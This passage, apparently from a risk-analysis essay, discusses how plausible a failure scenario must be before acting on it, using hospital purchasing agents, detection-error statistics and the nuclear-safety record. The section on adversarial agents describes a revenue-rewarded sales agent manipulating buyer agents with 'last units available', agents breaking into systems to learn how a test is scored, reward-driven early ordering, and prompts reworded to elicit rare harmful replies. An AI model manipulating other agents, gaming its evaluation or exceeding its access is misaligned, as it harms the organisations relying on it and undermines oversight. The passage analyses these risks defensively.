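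To apply this, the analyst imagines a test that picks the better-fitting of two models, and averages its two error rates: how often it rejects the baseline when the baseline is true, and how often it accepts the baseline when the alternative is true. A coin toss would score 50%. If the data are $N$ independent, normally distributed observations and the alternative moves the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations, the average is

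$$\text{detection error}=\Phi\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 weeks of data, the test misjudges a shift of 0.2 standard deviations about 16% of the time. The group should therefore keep the shifted model in play. Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound on the error, which works for a wide range of models but is loose in this case, at 30%. Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, gives a simple way to get exact values when the errors are independent and normal.

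The same test applies to an event that has never happened. Suppose the baseline rules out an ordering spiral, and the alternative gives it a chance of $\varepsilon$ each week. The test errs only if the alternative is true and no spiral occurs in $N$ weeks, so the average error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Relative entropy puts this alternative infinitely far from the baseline, but by average error the alternative remains plausible until the record is long enough to count against it.

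If the group keeps every alternative with a detection error of at least 10%, it gets these limits.

| Weeks of data | Largest shift in the mean | Largest weekly chance of a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 standard deviations | 33% |
| 25 | 0.51 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.6% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.4% |

A scenario passes if it meets the plausibility limit under at least one of the models the group has kept. At 100 weeks, the spiral matters far more than the shift. Raising average demand by 0.2 standard deviations only doubles the frequency of weeks with demand above 3.4, whereas a 1.6% weekly chance takes the spiral from impossible to almost once a year.

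The tolerated divergence shrinks as weeks without a failure accumulate. When the developer replaces the language model, the limit for the agents' behaviour should widen again to the value at the top of the table. The limits for demand and deliveries need not widen, because wards and lorries don't change with the software, so 100 weeks of data on them still count as 100.

This updating goes beyond the original theory. The decision maker in Anderson and colleagues' paper never learns, because he discounts the future and better data would take too long to arrive. The 10% threshold is also a choice, and a threshold of 20% would keep fewer models. A bigger problem is that data that fail to rule out a sensible idea can also fail to rule out a foolish one. A hundred ordinary weeks are equally compatible with a 1% weekly chance that both agents order only wheelchairs. The group needs another reason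 to take the spiral more seriously.

### Four positions on the limit

A long clean record is a weak reason to set a strict limit for a system that has never failed, since 100 clean weeks still allow a spiral in up to 3% of weeks. A strict limit also relies most heavily on the baseline model in the region where nobody has checked it. Supporters of a strict limit argue more convincingly that an unconstrained search returns many more impossible failures than possible ones, that each false alarm costs money and reduces managers' trust, and that managers have time for only a few reports. Their limited time is a good reason to rank the scenarios and send up the top few, but analysts can keep the others on file.

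The opposite view is that an unknown tail justifies a loose limit. If the data can't rule out a failure, and missing it would do more harm than investigating a false alarm, the group should admit the scenario. But the same data can't rule out opposite failures, such as agents ordering far too much or far too little in an epidemic. A cap on orders would stop runaway ordering but could leave a hospital without supplies in a real emergency, so the group can't simply take precautions against every scenario it admits. Supporters can answer that admitting a scenario only commits the group to examine it further. That works while examining it takes an hour of simulation, but it doesn't help the group decide which precautions to take.

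A different approach is to replace probability with the causal chain that would produce the failure. Testers can often test each step in the chain without waiting for the whole failure to happen. For the spiral, they could give one agent a surge in demand and see whether it places a very large order, show that order to the other agent, send 500 orders in an hour to a test copy of the supplier's system, and check the staff rota for times when nobody is watching. If every step works, the spiral could happen, even if the system has never failed.

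Steps that are feasible separately may still be impossible together. The supplier's system might accept 500 orders an hour while it has stock but suspend accounts when it runs out, which is when a spiral would be under way. Each test therefore has to start from the state where the previous one ended, and running the whole chain is better still. Testing feasibility also doesn't measure how often the chain would happen. If each of ten steps succeeds 1% of the time, every step is feasible, but the whole chain will almost never happen. So feasibility is only a reason to put a scenario on the list, and someone still has to decide how much to spend on it.

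The more serious objection to requiring a chain is that people can draw one only for mechanisms they understand. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about models that derive a system's reliability from its parts. Engineers usually base such a model on the design, so it leaves out the designer's mistakes. Failing to find a chain is therefore weak evidence against a scenario, even though a complete chain is strong evidence for it.

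The remaining position is to set a different limit for each precaution, because costs differ enormously and the strength of the evidence also varies. The reserve warehouse breaks even if there is one spiral in 20 years, and the order cap if there is one in 2,000. The group would therefore need about 60 years without a spiral to show that the warehouse is a waste of money, and about 6,000 to show the same for the cap. The record can't settle either question, but the evidence for the mechanism can at least distinguish between the two precautions.

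At £1,000 each, precautions against five hundred weakly plausible scenarios would cost £500,000 a year. In practice many scenarios share a remedy, since an order cap also limits the damage from a stolen password or a typing error, so the group should price the whole set of precautions rather than one for each scenario. Managers might also use a cheap precaution as an excuse to put off an expensive one. To prevent that, the group should write down in advance what evidence would justify the next step.

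| Evidence for the scenario | Response |
|---|---|
| Feasible, but with no known mechanism | Keep it on file and repeat the search after every change of model |
| A clear mechanism, with some steps tested | Cheap, reversible precautions, such as an alert or an order cap |
| The whole chain reproduced in a test copy | Costly precautions, if the harm is large and the starting conditions are not rare |
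| A near miss in real use | Costly precautions, or a pause until someone has repaired the fault |

This is the best of the four positions, largely because it uses the other three. A ranking saves the managers time, the detection-error method prevents the analysts from dismissing a scenario merely because it is new, and the causal chain determines when to spend serious money. The position works badly for a failure that has no cheap precaution. If the only remedy is to switch the agents off, the managers again face a yes-or-no decision.

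### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice when they had very few accidents to learn from. In the 1960s, American regulators judged a reactor and its site by a "maximum credible accident", usually the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Designers had to show that the public would be safe if it happened. They didn't have to provide for anything worse, because the regulators didn't consider it credible. The regulators thus set a strict limit on plausibility and looked for the worst case within it.

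The approach produced strong buildings and large emergency cooling systems, but it drew attention away from smaller faults. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, instead traced many sequences of equipment failures and human errors and estimated the probability of each. It concluded that small leaks and everyday disturbances contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break did. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

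The study included the right kind of accident, but its probability estimates were less convincing. It put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by 1979, so the estimate implied a roughly 2% chance of a meltdown by then. One event can't prove the estimate wrong, but a review panel had already reported in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, though the panel praised the method.

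Regulators kept the list of accidents that every design must withstand, but then added probabilistic assessment to find what the list had missed. They also limited how much anyone could claim from a good record. British guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety system.

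This history gives more reason to trace chains of events than to trust the probabilities attached to them. Reactor analysts also had the advantage of failure records for individual pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for the steps in a purchasing agent's reasoning, and a model update can change all of those steps overnight.

### When another agent chooses the conditions

Other agents may look for weaknesses in a purchasing system, unlike epidemics and storms. Suppose the supplier introduces an AI sales agent that is rewarded for revenue, and it discovers that the words "last units available" make both hospital agents double their orders. Even if those words appeared in none of the past 10,000 runs, the sales agent will send them as often as it can once they increase its revenue.

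Capability, access and cost are better guides here than the old frequency, which dates from before the discovery. To judge capability, the hospital group can give a comparable model the same information and a fixed budget, and see whether it finds the trick. To judge access, it can check which channels reach its agents. If the supplier can only fill in numbers on a form, it can't send the message. The group also has to compare cost with gain. It can expect a trick that costs £50 in computing to find and brings in £5,000 of extra orders.

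Angell and colleagues showed that rewording a prompt can make a rare response much more likely. At a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$, ordinary users would practically never get a harmful reply. But an agent that finds the wording with a 0.15% chance of a harmful reply and sends it 1,000 times has about a 78% chance of getting at least one.

Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice. This objection is sound for scenarios that depend on chance, but it is much weaker when someone else is running the same kind of search, because they can also find a failure that the tester found easily. A low likelihood under the baseline model should therefore count against an accidental scenario, but not against one that an agent has both the means and a reason to create.

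The agent does not have to be hostile. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. The hospitals' own agents could do something similar if the group rewards them only for never running out, since each would gain by ordering before the other.

An optimising agent can also look for ways around a precaution. If the hospitals cap the number of orders per hour, a sales agent might encourage larger orders instead. The group should therefore repeat the search with each new precaution in place. It should also expect some manipulation to be too small for its data to detect. A supplier that slowed its deliveries by 0.2 standard deviations would have about a 1 in 6 chance of passing the statistical test after 100 weeks.

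### Near misses and the first incident

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling too early. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

Near misses provide information that a count of failures can't. Suppose the two purchasing agents bid each other up five times in 100 weeks, and a clerk stopped them each time. If the clerk would miss one such episode in ten, the chance of a full spiral is about 0.5% a week. The absence of any full spiral in those 100 weeks, alone, shows only that the chance is below about 3% a week. The near misses also show that the earlier steps of the chain can occur in sequence in the real system, which testing each step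 separately might not show.

How far a near miss should loosen the limit depends on what stopped the failure. If the clerk's job is to watch for unusual orders, the safeguard worked, and the group should test how often it would fail. If she happened to be looking at the screen, only luck prevented the spiral, and the group should respond almost as if it had happened. The group should also be cautious about the number of near misses, because reports often double when managers start asking staff for them, even though the risk is the same.

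A first failure changes the estimated rate by an amount that depends on how firm the earlier estimate was. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, the expected rate after $x$ failures in time $t_0$ is

$$\frac{a+x}{b+t_0}$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the prior belief, which by itself gives a rate of $a/b$. Suppose two analysts both start by expecting one spiral in 1,000 weeks. One is confident, with $a=1$ and $b=1{,}000$, and the other is guessing, with $a=0.1$ and $b=100$. If the first spiral comes within 100 weeks, the confident analyst's estimate is twice what it would have been without the spiral, at 1 in 550. The other's is eleven times as high, at about 1 in 180. For a system without a history, nobody has earned the confident analyst's prior, so the first incident should move the limit a long way.

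The group can estimate how far to loosen the limit by scoring the incident with the data it had the day before. The new limit should be at least loose enough to admit the incident. The group should also review the scenarios it rejected with similar scores or for the same reason. If the incident scored practically zero, as the 2021 heatwave did, loosening the limit that far would admit everything. In that case the baseline model is at fault, and the group has to replace it before setting a sensible limit.

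Once someone has repaired the fault, managers will want to tighten the limit again. Littlewood and Strigini advise against trusting a repair so quickly, because it can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in it except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The record for the repaired part of the purchasing system therefore restarts at zero weeks.
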